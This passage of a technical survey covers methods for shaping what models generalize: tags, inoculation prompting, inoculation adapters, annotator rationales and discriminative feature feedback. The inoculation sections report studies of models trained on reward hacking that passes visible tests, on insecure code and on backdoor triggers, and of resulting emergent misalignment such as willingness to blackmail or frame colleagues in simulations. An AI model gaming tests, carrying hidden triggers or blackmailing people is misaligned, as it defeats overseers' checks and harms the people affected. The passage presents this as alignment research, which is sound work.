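A tag is part of the input, so it affects the gradient, the direction in which an example pushes the model's weights. Let $g_d$ be the gradient for a definition and $g_q$ the gradient for a question about the same person. In plain gradient descent, a small step of size $\eta$ on the definition changes the error on the question by about

$$-\eta\, g_d \cdot g_q .$$

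If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this similarity for the second-stage people after training only on the first stage. It was higher for definitions with the reliable tag, so learning those definitions was already going to improve the answers more, even though the model had not yet seen any of them.

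Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't know what causes the alignment. Training on small batches is known to favor weights for which the gradients of different examples agree, which would fit the effect of batch size. Another possibility is that the model stores the two kinds of definition in different places and learns to use only one. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the result as the model inferring that one source is reliable because that would explain the training answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues find a similar interpretation helpful, that the tags come to mean something like "true" and "false", but they doubt that anyone could have predicted the result from it.

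Like an ostensive cue, such as the adult's eye contact in the experiments with children, the reliable tag makes the learner apply the same content more widely without indicating a particular feature. But the model has to learn what the tags mean, from about 1,000 definitions with each tag and from questions that show which definitions to trust. This is closer to Heyes's account, in which infants learn from experience what eye contact predicts. Another difference is that the tag indicates whether a statement is true, whereas natural pedagogy concerns whether it is general. Each definition contained only one fact, so the experiment doesn't show whether a tag can make a model choose between competing features.

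Control tokens are a more direct use of tags. An overseer might put one token before good texts and another before bad ones, then include the "good" token in every prompt after training. The model learns from both kinds of text but produces only the good kind. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, point out that such methods need labels that separate desired from undesired outputs. Those labels don't help when each output has both desired and undesired features.

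### Spanish in capital letters

Inoculation prompting is meant for that situation. The prompt is an instruction, present only in training, to show an unwanted trait found in the data, so that the model shows less of it afterwards. Unlike a random string, the instruction uses words whose meaning the model has already learned. Wichers and colleagues introduced the method at about the same time as Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in papers that share the title *Inoculation Prompting*.

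Tan and colleagues rewrote the answers to a set of math questions in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on this data, GPT-4.1 used both Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations. The researchers then trained a new model with "You always speak in Spanish" added to each training prompt. When tested without that instruction, it replied in English and still often used capitals. When the training prompts had an instruction about capitals instead, the model replied in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals. The training answers were the same in both cases, so the instruction determined which of two perfectly correlated features the model generalized.

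Their explanation is that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. As a simplified example, suppose a model gives a trait in the training answer a probability of $p$. The error is $-\log p$, and the push toward the trait, measured on the log-odds scale, is $1 - p$. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Training prompt | Probability of Spanish | Push toward Spanish | Probability of capitals | Push toward capitals |
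|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1% | 0.99 | 1% | 0.99 |
| "You always speak in Spanish" | 99% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.99 |

The instruction cuts the push toward Spanish by a factor of 99 and leaves the push toward capitals unchanged. Measurements on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, fit this account. With the Spanish instruction, English answers in capitals soon became very probable under a neutral prompt, while the probability of Spanish answers without capitals stopped rising early.

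In a more direct test, Tan and colleagues first trained a model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then used these phrases as inoculation prompts. "You are Bob" suppressed Spanish about as well as the plain instruction did, but "You are Alice" was much less effective at suppressing capitals. So a learned association can make a phrase work as an inoculation prompt, but not reliably.

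### Naming a spurious feature

Wichers and colleagues applied the method to a spurious feature that an overseer might face in practice. They trained Llama 3 8B to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 2 or less. They reversed this correlation in the test data. When they added an instruction to the training prompts that reviews about ambiance have higher sentiment, the model regained most of the accuracy lost to the correlation. Specific wording worked better than vague wording, and instructions about food or shoe size instead of ambiance did much worse.

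These instructions describe the spurious rule as if it were part of the task, like the earlier instruction to answer at length and with confidence. They require no new examples, which is an advantage over a teaching set.

In another experiment, every training example was code that passed the one test the model could see but failed on other inputs. Exploiting a weakness in the scoring like this is called reward hacking. With two of four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct solutions more often after training on this code than before. Wichers and colleagues suggest that it learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the examples without adopting the hack.

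The method can also limit emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow narrow fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music, and each caused some broad misbehavior. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the broad misbehavior in all three cases, while the models still learned the narrow behavior. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three 6.9-billion-parameter models.

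### Choosing the prompt

Wichers and colleagues found that an overseer can partly predict how well a prompt will inoculate by measuring, before training, how strongly it brings out the unwanted behavior.

| Unwanted behavior | Model | Correlation between eliciting and inoculating |
|---|---|---|
| Rating ambiance reviews higher | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.90 |
| Toxic replies | Qwen 2 7B base | 0.69 |
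| Agreeing with wrong answers | Gemma 2B Instruct | 0.57 |
| Reward hacking | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 |

The check is more useful for ruling prompts out than for finding the best one. When the behavior was agreeing with wrong answers, every prompt that failed to bring it out also failed to inoculate, but three prompts that brought it out strongly didn't inoculate well either. On the coding task, none of the prompts made Qwen 2 base hack before training, yet some still inoculated. Small changes in wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's tendency to agree with wrong answers much more than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

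Prompts unrelated to the trait generally did little. Tan and colleagues tried a meaningless string and a placebo that resembled a working prompt but didn't mention the flaw in the code, and neither prevented emergent misalignment. An irrelevant prompt can still have some effect, because a model may learn to show a trait only when that prompt is present. This can suppress wanted traits along with unwanted ones. In tests on GPT-4.1, inoculating against Spanish also made the model learn to write in capitals less well, though this did not happen with Qwen2.5-7B. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) reports that inoculation suppresses accompanying traits more when the model is trained on the words of the prompt as well as the answers.

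Suppressing a trait doesn't always produce the behavior an overseer wants instead. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* examines models that agree with users' false claims. On a test that blocks shortcuts, inoculated models rarely corrected those claims.

Wichers and colleagues note that the method requires knowing the unwanted behavior in advance, but a general description may sometimes be enough. Tan and colleagues trained a model on code that was insecure only when the request contained a secret trigger. A training prompt that said the model was evil when it saw "an unusual token" made the trigger largely ineffective, even though the prompt did not include the trigger. Prompts that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective.

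### Reinforcement learning

Both original papers used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates fixed answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so asking for bad behavior during training can make that behavior more common. But MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that inoculation worked in Anthropic's production training. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that it cut emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90%.

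In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect in a smaller, public setup. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so the model could pass only by cheating. It learned to cheat almost every time and became more willing to blackmail someone or frame a colleague in simulated scenarios. When the training prompt described reward hacking as acceptable in this setting, the model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Documents that made the same point before training did not keep the scores this low.

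A model that cheats against its instructions may learn that it is the kind of model that cheats. The prompt in this experiment removed the reason to draw that conclusion by permitting the behavior it requested. Five runs per condition make the result more credible, but it may not hold for every model. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

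### Traits that stay tied to the prompt

Inoculated models can still show the unwanted trait, sometimes in response to a harmless prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The model behaved well without a system prompt but gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code gave misaligned answers with that prompt.

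Another of their experiments used 90 answers that matched facts about Hitler's life, such as a favorite composer. Without inoculation, models trained on this data gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question asked for the same unusual answer format. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", which largely or completely removed the behavior in most runs when there was no system prompt. With the inoculation prompt present, however, the model claimed to be Hitler nearly every time, and it also did so at substantial rates when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With a differently worded inoculation prompt, the behavior returned only under prompts very similar to it.

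These failures follow from the proposed mechanism. The instruction lets the model fit the data by linking the trait to the prompt instead of making the trait general, but nothing in training specifies which other prompts should count as similar. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that bring a trait back most strongly put the model in an internal state close to the one it was in during inoculated training. This similarity predicted the trait's return better than similarity in wording or meaning did, so an overseer could use it to choose which prompts to test. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviors in Qwen2.5 models.

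Training a model on its own answers makes some models less likely to give misaligned replies when a prompt resembles the inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. When another model had written the answers, repeating the inoculation prompt at test time produced misaligned replies to unrelated questions about 22% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was about 12%, and similar or opposite prompts no longer triggered misaligned replies. Training on their own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including the reasoning behind the answers in the training data also reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it.

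### Adding clean examples without the instruction

If every training example comes with an inoculation prompt, the model never sees the wanted behavior without that prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. These are disagreement cases, such as French answers in ordinary type when most of the data is French in capitals. The researchers paired the clean examples with many different prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait, and inoculated the rest of the data. The clean examples made up 5% of the data, but the researchers repeated them until they filled 25% of training.

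In all six setups, the models showed the unwanted trait less often under ordinary prompts than models trained with standard inoculation did. On average, they also kept more of the wanted trait. Part of this gain came from repeating the disagreement cases, which helped even when those cases also had the inoculation prompt. Giving them their own varied prompts helped further. An overseer who isn't sure whether an example is clean should inoculate it, because treating a mixed example as clean brought back much more of the unwanted trait than treating a clean example as mixed did.

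### A new token with a taught meaning

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned tag with inoculation. The researchers added a new token to a model's vocabulary, hoping it would have no existing associations that later prompts could trigger. They first trained the model on documents in which AI systems misbehave in a special mode named by the token and behave normally outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous financial, medical and sports advice with the token in the prompt, and tested the model without the token.

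A model with 120 billion parameters trained with the documents gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for one trained with the same prompts but without the documents. Misalignment on broader tests fell from 41% to 17%. The model also learned harmless features of the training answers, such as writing in German. But part of the effect came from having any special mode. Documents about harmless modes, including one in which the model relates everything to baking, lowered misalignment on the broader tests by about 13 percentage points on average, compared with about 20 for documents about unsafe behavior.

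The new token did not keep the behavior contained. Telling the model in ordinary words that it was in "quarantine mode" raised the rate of risky advice from 21% to 51%. The method worked better with 300 million tokens of documents than with much smaller or much larger sets, and it wasn't consistently effective in a 30-billion-parameter model. Ordinary inoculation prompts prevented risky advice better and did about equally well on the broader tests, so teaching a new token has not yet been worth the effort in supervised fine-tuning. In a reinforcement-learning task that rewarded only harmful advice, the model trained on the widest mix of documents stayed well behaved in every run, but inoculation prompting did not achieve this.

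### Inoculation adapters

Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with a removable set of weights. They use low-rank adapters (LoRA), small matrices that training adds to a model's existing weights. The method has three steps:

1. Train an inoculation adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Freeze that adapter, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the mixed data.
3. Discard the inoculation adapter and keep the second one.

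Leaving out scaling factors, a layer with original weights $W$ and input $x$ computes

$$Wx + B_u A_u x + B_t A_t x$$

during the second step. Here $B_u A_u$ is the frozen inoculation adapter and $B_t A_t$ is the one in training. The frozen adapter already produces the unwanted trait, so the other adapter has little reason to learn it. The deployed model computes only $Wx + B_t A_t x$.

A prompt can only bring out what a model is able and willing to do, but an adapter can learn a new trait first. In one test, the training answers were French text in a cipher that shifts the first letter of each word by seven places, the second by eight, and so on, so "oui" becomes "vcr". The model could not write in this cipher on request, and inoculation prompting failed to stop it from learning to. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, even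 though none of the training answers were in ordinary French. Adapters also worked against hate speech, which a safety-trained model refused to write when prompted, and partly worked against flattery in a base model that followed instructions poorly.

Adapters also left fewer prompts that unexpectedly triggered the unwanted trait. Riché and colleagues tested three setups with prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. These prompts brought back the trait after inoculation prompting, but after training with the basic adapter they did not raise it above its level in the original model. An automated search for other triggers found none, though the researchers consider this weak evidence.

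Across nine setups, the basic adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits but preserved less of the wanted traits than inoculation prompting. Versions with learned gates, which turn the adapter down for some inputs, preserved more but suppressed less. The version that preserved the most also had several clear triggers. The averages are too uncertain to tell how much better adapters are than the best alternatives.

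The adapter has to contain the right trait. A random adapter of the same size had almost no effect, and one trained on an unrelated trait was much less effective. But the inoculation adapter's training data doesn't have to resemble the task. In the French experiment on dangerous sports advice, the researchers trained it on general conversations rewritten to be malicious. On average over six setups, adapters trained on unrelated data like this suppressed the unwanted trait about as well as adapters trained on the task's own questions. An overseer could therefore build one adapter for a common fault and reuse it.

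## Marking the evidence: annotator rationales and feature feedback

A tag applies to a whole training example, but an overseer can also ask the annotator (the person who labels the example) to highlight the part that justifies the label. This highlight, or a short note that serves the same purpose, is called a rationale. For instance, the annotator would approve the answer about the Thirty Years' War and highlight "1648".

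### What a mark adds to a label

In the earlier example, answers have 20 yes-or-no features, of which only three matter (correct, relevant and polite). There are $\binom{20}{3} = 1{,}140$ ways to choose three of the 20, so an annotator who names the right three conveys $\log_2 1{,}140$, or about 10 bits. A yes-or-no label conveys at most 1 bit on average. A rare verdict can convey more, as the first approval in the five-example teaching set did, but then the more common verdict conveys very little.

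One approved answer with a complete rationale can therefore replace all five examples. The overseer approves an answer that has all 20 features, which excludes every rule that forbids any of them, and marks the three that are required. Because the rationale is complete, the lack of other marks shows that the remaining 17 don't matter. Without the marks, the overseer would need three rejected answers to show that the three features are required and a second approved answer to show that the other 17 aren't.

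That last step works only if the rationale is complete. If the annotator may have overlooked something, any of the 17 unmarked features could matter, and $2^{17}$, or 131,072, rules still fit. The overseer then still needs the second approved answer, but not the rejected ones. Training methods differ in how strongly they treat an unmarked feature as irrelevant.

### Contrast examples with the evidence deleted

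Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, introduced a way to train a model on evidence highlighted by an annotator. One of the researchers highlighted the phrases in 1,800 film reviews that would persuade someone to see or avoid the film, about nine per review. For each phrase, the researchers made a contrast example by deleting it from the review, because a good model should be less confident in its classification without that evidence.

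They built this into a support vector machine. Let $x$ be a review as a list of word features, $y$ its label (+1 or −1), $w$ the model's weights and $v$ the review without one highlighted phrase. Besides the usual requirement that $y\,(w \cdot x) \ge 1$, up to some slack, the model has to satisfy

$$y\,(w \cdot x - w \cdot v) \ge \mu\,(1 - \xi) .$$

The margin $\mu$ is how far the score should fall when the phrase is removed, and $\xi$ lets the model miss that target for a penalty. Since $x - v$ contains only the removed words, the constraint requires those words, taken together, to count toward the label. If the phrase is "the romance was enchanting", the constraint doesn't determine which of the four words should get the weight. It also places no requirement on unmarked words, so an annotator who misses a phrase does no direct harm.

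The table shows accuracy on 200 other reviews from the same collection.

| Training reviews | No marks | Marks on half the reviews | Marks on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 86.9% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | 88.5% | 91.7% | 92.2% |

Most of the gain came from marking the first half. Two ablations show that the unmarked text matters too. A classifier trained on reviews without their marked phrases did worse than one trained on whole reviews, and one trained only on the marked phrases did worse still.

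To find out what marks cost, Zaidan and colleagues timed four other annotators, two researchers and two paid students, on small sets of reviews.

| Annotator | Phrases marked per review | Share also marked, at least partly, by someone else | Time for label and marks, relative to label alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 5.0 | 91% | 1.6 times |
| Second student | 10.1 | 81% | 4.5 times |
| First researcher | 6.5 | 91% | 1.9 times |
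| Second researcher | 11.4 | 76% | 2.4 times |

An annotator already has to find the evidence to choose a label, so most of the extra time goes into highlighting it. If marking doubles the time per review, labeling 800 reviews and marking half of them takes as long as labeling 1,200, and it gave better results than labeling 1,600. For the second student, marking those reviews would have taken longer than labeling 800 more. Marking is still fairly quick. The annotators needed roughly one to three and a half minutes per review, while the workers who rewrote film reviews for Kaushik and colleagues needed about five.

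Because the test reviews came from the same collection, these results don't show whether the marks changed which features the model would rely on elsewhere.

### Penalizing sensitivity to everything else

Deleting evidence works less well for images. Zaidan and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 8, which differs from a 0 by the crossing in the middle. An annotator can highlight the crossing, but turning those pixels white or black creates new shapes that may affect the model's prediction.

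Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, leave the input as it is and penalize the model for being sensitive to the wrong parts of it. They measure sensitivity with the input gradient, which is how much the output changes when one input value changes slightly. Their mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 if part $d$ of example $n$ is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. If an annotator highlights the evidence, the mask can cover everything outside it. Training minimizes

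$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Bigr)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

The first term rewards right answers, with $\hat y_{nk}$ as the predicted probability of class $k$. The second is the penalty on irrelevant parts, and the third discourages large weights $\theta$. For a linear model with two classes, the penalty on an irrelevant feature is $w_d^2(1-2p)^2$, where $w_d$ is the feature's weight and $p$ the predicted probability of one class. Training therefore shrinks that weight, most strongly on examples where the model's prediction is confident.

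Ross and colleagues trained a network on a small artificial dataset in which two rules fitted the labels perfectly: the four corner pixels had the same color, or the three pixels at the top middle all had different colors. Without marks, the network learned the corner rule every time. When the corners were marked as irrelevant, it learned the other rule. This took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough when every training batch included some of them.

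They also tested the penalty on data where the shortcut stops working. They added a gray patch to a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The patch's shade revealed the digit in training but was random in the test. A network trained on labels alone classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. Marking the patches as irrelevant raised test accuracy to about 96%, the level of a network trained on ordinary digits. In another test, they combined medical measurements with four unrelated flower measurements that also predicted the label. Removing the flower measurements at test time lowered accuracy from 92% to 81%, and marking them as irrelevant in training almost entirely prevented the drop.

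An overseer can't use held-out data to choose the strength $\lambda_1$ if that data contains the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues suggest raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about the same size.

The penalty can also help an overseer who doesn't know what to mark. Ross and colleagues train a model, treat the parts of the input it was most sensitive to as irrelevant, and train again. Each round yields a model that relies on different features, and an expert can examine the resulting models. On the artificial images, this procedure found both rules and then no others. On the digits, the second model no longer relied on the patches, although in some cases a later model relied on them again.

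### Predicting the label and the marks together

A third approach treats the marks as something else to predict. Zaidan and colleagues proposed choosing the weights $\theta$ that maximize

$$\prod_i p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\; p(r_i \mid x_i, y_i, \theta) ,$$

where $r_i$ is the rationale for example $i$. The second factor describes how an annotator who judges by $\theta$ would mark the text, and it can allow for limited patience or a habit of marking some kinds of phrase more than others. If weights explain the labels but would make the actual marks surprising, this factor counts against them. *Modeling Annotators* (2008) carried out the idea on film reviews and reports significant gains in accuracy for each annotator.

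Neural versions usually add a second loss instead. In the standard setup that Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, start from, one network selects words and another predicts the label from the selection. For a text of $L$ words, the two train together on

$$\ell(y, \hat y) + \frac{\lambda}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \ell(\alpha_i, \hat\alpha_i) ,$$

where $\ell$ is the usual prediction error, $\alpha_i$ is 1 if the annotator marked word $i$, and $\hat\alpha_i$ is the model's guess. Unlike the contrast examples, this loss treats an unmarked word as irrelevant, since the model pays for selecting it.

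If no human marks guide the selection, the two networks can develop a private code, much like the teacher that conveyed "dog" with a picture of a giraffe. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, describe how the selecting network may work out the label itself and signal it through the kind of word it picks. Their model classifies the full text and separately learns to mark the words behind its answer, so the marks can't determine the answer. They report that these marks match human ones better than those of earlier methods, though the model wasn't trained on human marks.

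### Naming the feature that separates two cases

All these methods collect marks in advance. An annotator can also wait until the model makes a mistake and then name the feature it missed. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) works out what such corrections can guarantee.

In each round, the learner classifies a new item and points to an earlier item that it considers similar. Suppose it says that a seahorse is a mammal, like a horse. The teacher gives the correct label, fish, and a feature that separates seahorses from horses, "lives in water". The feature only has to separate a group of fish that includes seahorses from a group of mammals that includes horses. It doesn't have to separate all fish from all mammals, and this one doesn't, because whales live in water too.

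If the items fall into $m$ such groups, the learner makes at most $m^2$ mistakes, however many features there are. The learner keeps a list of rules, each tied to an item it remembers, and a default label for anything that fits no rule. When the default is wrong, the learner starts a new rule with the feature the teacher names. When a rule is wrong, the learner adds the opposite of the feature the teacher names to that rule. Every mistake therefore adds one feature to one rule. No group can start more than one rule, and each feature added to an existing rule permanently excludes another group from it, so there are at most $m$ rules with at most $m$ features each. Dasgupta and colleagues show that the algorithm can be forced to make at least $(m-1)(m-2)/2$ mistakes, so this bound can't be much better.

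The test used 101 animals, described by 21 features and divided into seven classes. In the reported run, the learner made 14 mistakes before it classified every animal correctly, even though the simulated teacher picked a separating feature at random each time.

For yes-or-no labels, a variant makes at most $m(k+1)$ mistakes if the approved items are those that meet any of $m$ conditions with $k$ features each. The rule "correct, relevant and polite" is one condition with three features, so the limit is four mistakes. With 20 features to choose from, a learner given only labels and the number of required features can guarantee at most 10 mistakes by following the majority of the rules that fit the labels so far. With 20,000 features, that limit rises to 40, while the limit with feature feedback is still four.

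However, the teacher has to name features that hold for whole groups. Saying that a seahorse has a curled tail and a horse doesn't is true of those two animals, but it misleads the learner about other fish in the seahorse's group. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) proves that learning is still possible when the teacher is imperfect, with limits on the learner's mistakes that still don't depend on the number of features.

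Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, develop a more general theory that allows any set of possible teachers. They construct a case in which a learner with feature feedback makes at most one mistake, while a learner with only labels can make any number. Their results are less encouraging when the feedback contains errors. They prove that if it fits none of the expected teachers exactly, no general method can bring the learner's average number of mistakes down to that of the best-fitting teacher. With labels alone, such methods exist whenever the problem is learnable from error-free labels.

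A NIPS reviewer of *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018) objected that the scheme seems to shift the whole effort of building the model to the user. That is a fair description of the theory, because the learner's rules consist entirely of features the teacher supplied. The effort may be worthwhile for an overseer who wants to control which features count.

### When marks don't help

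Carton and colleagues tried joint training with BERT on three tasks. The middle column shows results for the standard method from the formula above, and the last column shows results for the best of up to 72 variants.

| Task | Labels only | Standard joint training | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions about a passage (MultiRC) | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| Claims checked against Wikipedia (FEVER) | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
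| Whether one sentence follows from another (E-SNLI) | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

Standard training on annotators' marks lowered accuracy on two of the three tasks. The best variants were more accurate than training on labels alone, but one of the gains, 0.4 points, was not statistically significant.

To find out why, the researchers showed BERT only the marked text. On the questions about a passage, this raised accuracy from 68% to 74%, so the marks contained useful information. When the researchers randomly deleted part of each mark, the advantage lasted until about 40% of the marked words were gone. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less damage. Learning to select too little text therefore hurts a model more than learning to select too much, but the standard loss treats both errors alike. Of the changes the researchers tried, penalizing missed words more heavily helped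 most consistently. On two of the tasks, tagging the selected words as important and leaving the rest visible also helped.

Some marks misled the model. BERT answered about a quarter of the questions wrongly when it saw only the marked text, and it would have got 27% of those right with the full passage. In checking the claim that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros., for example, the annotator didn't mark the sentence that names Legendary's actual owner, which made the claim harder to refute. Carton and colleagues tried ignoring such marks during training, but this did not improve accuracy on any task, perhaps because it left the model with too few marks to learn from.

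In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) studied when explanations of single examples help. In their task, a model sees a row of 20 numbers and must say whether one number occurs more often than another. The first two numbers in the row determine which pair to compare, but the connection is arbitrary. If a row starts with 962 and 1, for example, the model must say whether it contains more 80s than 40s, and the explanation lists the numbers involved. A model that could look up explanations from earlier rows reached more than 95% accuracy, compared with less than 65% without explanations.

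The same method brought no improvement on three real datasets with human-written explanations. Hase and Bansal suggest that a pretrained model may already contain the information in an explanation, or may be able to infer it from the input. If so, explanations could still help when the input isn't enough to infer that information, such as when two features always occur together. But even on the artificial task, explanations helped the model rely on the right one of two correlated features only in a narrow range of situations. The study used RoBERTa, so current models may well make better use of explanations.

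### Marks on small image datasets

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that gradient penalties fail partly because two objectives pull the same weights in different directions, and partly because gradients are an unreliable guide to what a model uses. They instead alternate between two training steps. In the first, they train the whole image network on labels. In the second, they blank out everything outside the marked region and train one extra layer to make the network's internal features for the full image resemble those for the blanked-out version. Only that layer changes in the second step, so this step can't undo what the rest of the network has learned.

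They tested this on drawings of foxes and cats that differ in head shape, on triangles that point up or down, and on photographs of two bird species that differ in beak size. They also added a spurious feature to the training images, a small square whose position or color revealed the label, and tested the networks on images without it, where chance accuracy is 50%.

| Training images | Added square | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Two-step method |
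|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 foxes and cats | no | 83.7% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| 1,000 foxes and cats | yes | 60.1% | 60.5% | 72.8% |
| 100 triangles | no | 68.7% | 64.3% | 87.4% |
| 100 triangles | yes | 60.6% | 57.5% | 78.4% |
| 60 birds | no | 68.4% | 74.9% | 86.0% |
| 60 birds | yes | 69.8% | 73.3% | 87.8% |

The two-step method did best in every row, but on the drawings the square still lowered its score by 9 to 18 percentage points. More marked images didn't help. With the square present, the method scored 72.9% after 50 drawings of foxes and cats, and 72.8% after 1,000. Tao and Shokri acknowledge that they can't make a model use only the right evidence.

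In this table, the gradient penalty clearly beat labels alone only on the birds. In Ross and colleagues' experiments, it had almost entirely removed the effect of the shortcuts. One likely reason for the difference is that Ross and colleagues marked the shortcut itself, while Tao and Shokri marked the evidence. Their networks and datasets also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

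Marks were most worthwhile when data was scarce. With marks on 50 drawings of foxes and cats, the networks reached 75.0%, about the same as with labels alone on 500. Tao and Shokri put the price of a label at 1.2 cents and a mark at another 3.6, so the 50 marked drawings would cost \$2.40 and the 500 labeled ones \$6.00. They conclude that marks are the better buy, but their figures suggest that this changes as the dataset grows. Labeling and marking 500 drawings cost \$24 and gave 87.4%, while labeling 1,500 cost \$18 and gave 88.1%.

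### Preferences with reasons attached

Reward models learn from comparisons, which are no more specific than labels. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) give the example of a person who prefers one of two mushrooms that differ in color, shape, weight and other features. The comparison doesn't reveal which of those features mattered.

They add two kinds of information. The first is a separate comparison for each feature, such as which mushroom has the better color. The reward model learns from these comparisons as it does from comparisons of whole mushrooms, except that it uses the feature's share of the reward instead of the total. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the errors on the feature comparisons and the whole-mushroom comparisons.

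The second addition assumes that any feature the person doesn't name as a reason for their choice is irrelevant. It swaps the values of those features between the two mushrooms and keeps the preference. If someone prefers a light green mushroom to a heavy red one because of its color, they should also prefer a heavy green one to a light red one. When six features differ and only one matters, a single comparison yields $2^5 = 32$ versions of the pair. These are the variations described in the section on contrasting examples, but no one has to write them.

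In simulations, the combined method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than ordinary preference training, and its advantage was largest when few features mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task in which real people described their preferences in their own words and GPT-4 identified the features they meant.

Peng and colleagues then divided 36 people into three groups of 12. One group only compared mushrooms, another also compared every feature, and the third compared mushrooms and described what mattered. Comparing every feature took significantly longer than comparing mushrooms alone. Adding the descriptions didn't take significantly longer, but with 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The participants also knew exactly which features counted because they were applying scoring rules that the researchers had given them,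 while people who judge by their own taste may not know this.

Annotators may not mention a feature that matters if both options have it. Someone choosing between two polite answers, for example, has no reason to mention politeness. Peng and colleagues' method handles this case because it only swaps values that occur in the pair, and swapping two equal values changes nothing. They also considered filling in any possible value for an unmentioned feature, which in this example would teach the model that a rude answer is as good as a polite one.

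Swapping a feature between two examples is also much harder in text than in a table of mushroom features. Peng and colleagues give the example of toxicity, which nobody can swap between two answers without rewriting them. Srivastava and colleagues' matched-content ties are the closest equivalent to swapping in text.

A rubric, a list of qualities that a good answer should have, turns reasons into a standing rule. Besides using such a list to generate contrasts, as Srivastava and colleagues did, an overseer can have each quality scored separately and define the reward as

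$$R(a) = \sum_j w_j\, s_j(a) ,$$

where $s_j(a)$ is the answer's score for quality $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight. Length then has no weight of its own, but it can still affect the reward if a grader gives long answers higher scores for accuracy. The overseer would have to check each score for the same biases as an overall rating. A rubric also treats silence as meaningful, since any quality that isn't on the list gets a weight of zero.

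### Missing and disputed marks

Zaidan and colleagues told annotators that they didn't need to mark everything. To simulate a less diligent annotator, they kept only a random share of the marks in every review. The results were not noticeably different from keeping all the marks in the same share of reviews. Their contrast method is well suited to incomplete marking because it ignores missing marks. Incomplete marking is a bigger risk for methods that treat unmarked text as irrelevant. Of two students in the study, the second's marks covered 70% of the phrases the first had marked, but the first's covered only 42% of the second's. They mostly disagreed about how many phrases to mark. If training treated the first student's unmarked text as irrelevant, it would contradict more than half of the second student's marks.

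Sometimes annotators marked the same words as evidence for opposite verdicts. One researcher highlighted "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason to see a film, while the other highlighted part of the same passage as a reason to avoid it. The highlights alone don't show which words should count or in which direction. An overseer could send such cases back to the annotators, since opposite labels on the same words suggest that they read the passage differently.

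### Reasons chosen after the verdict

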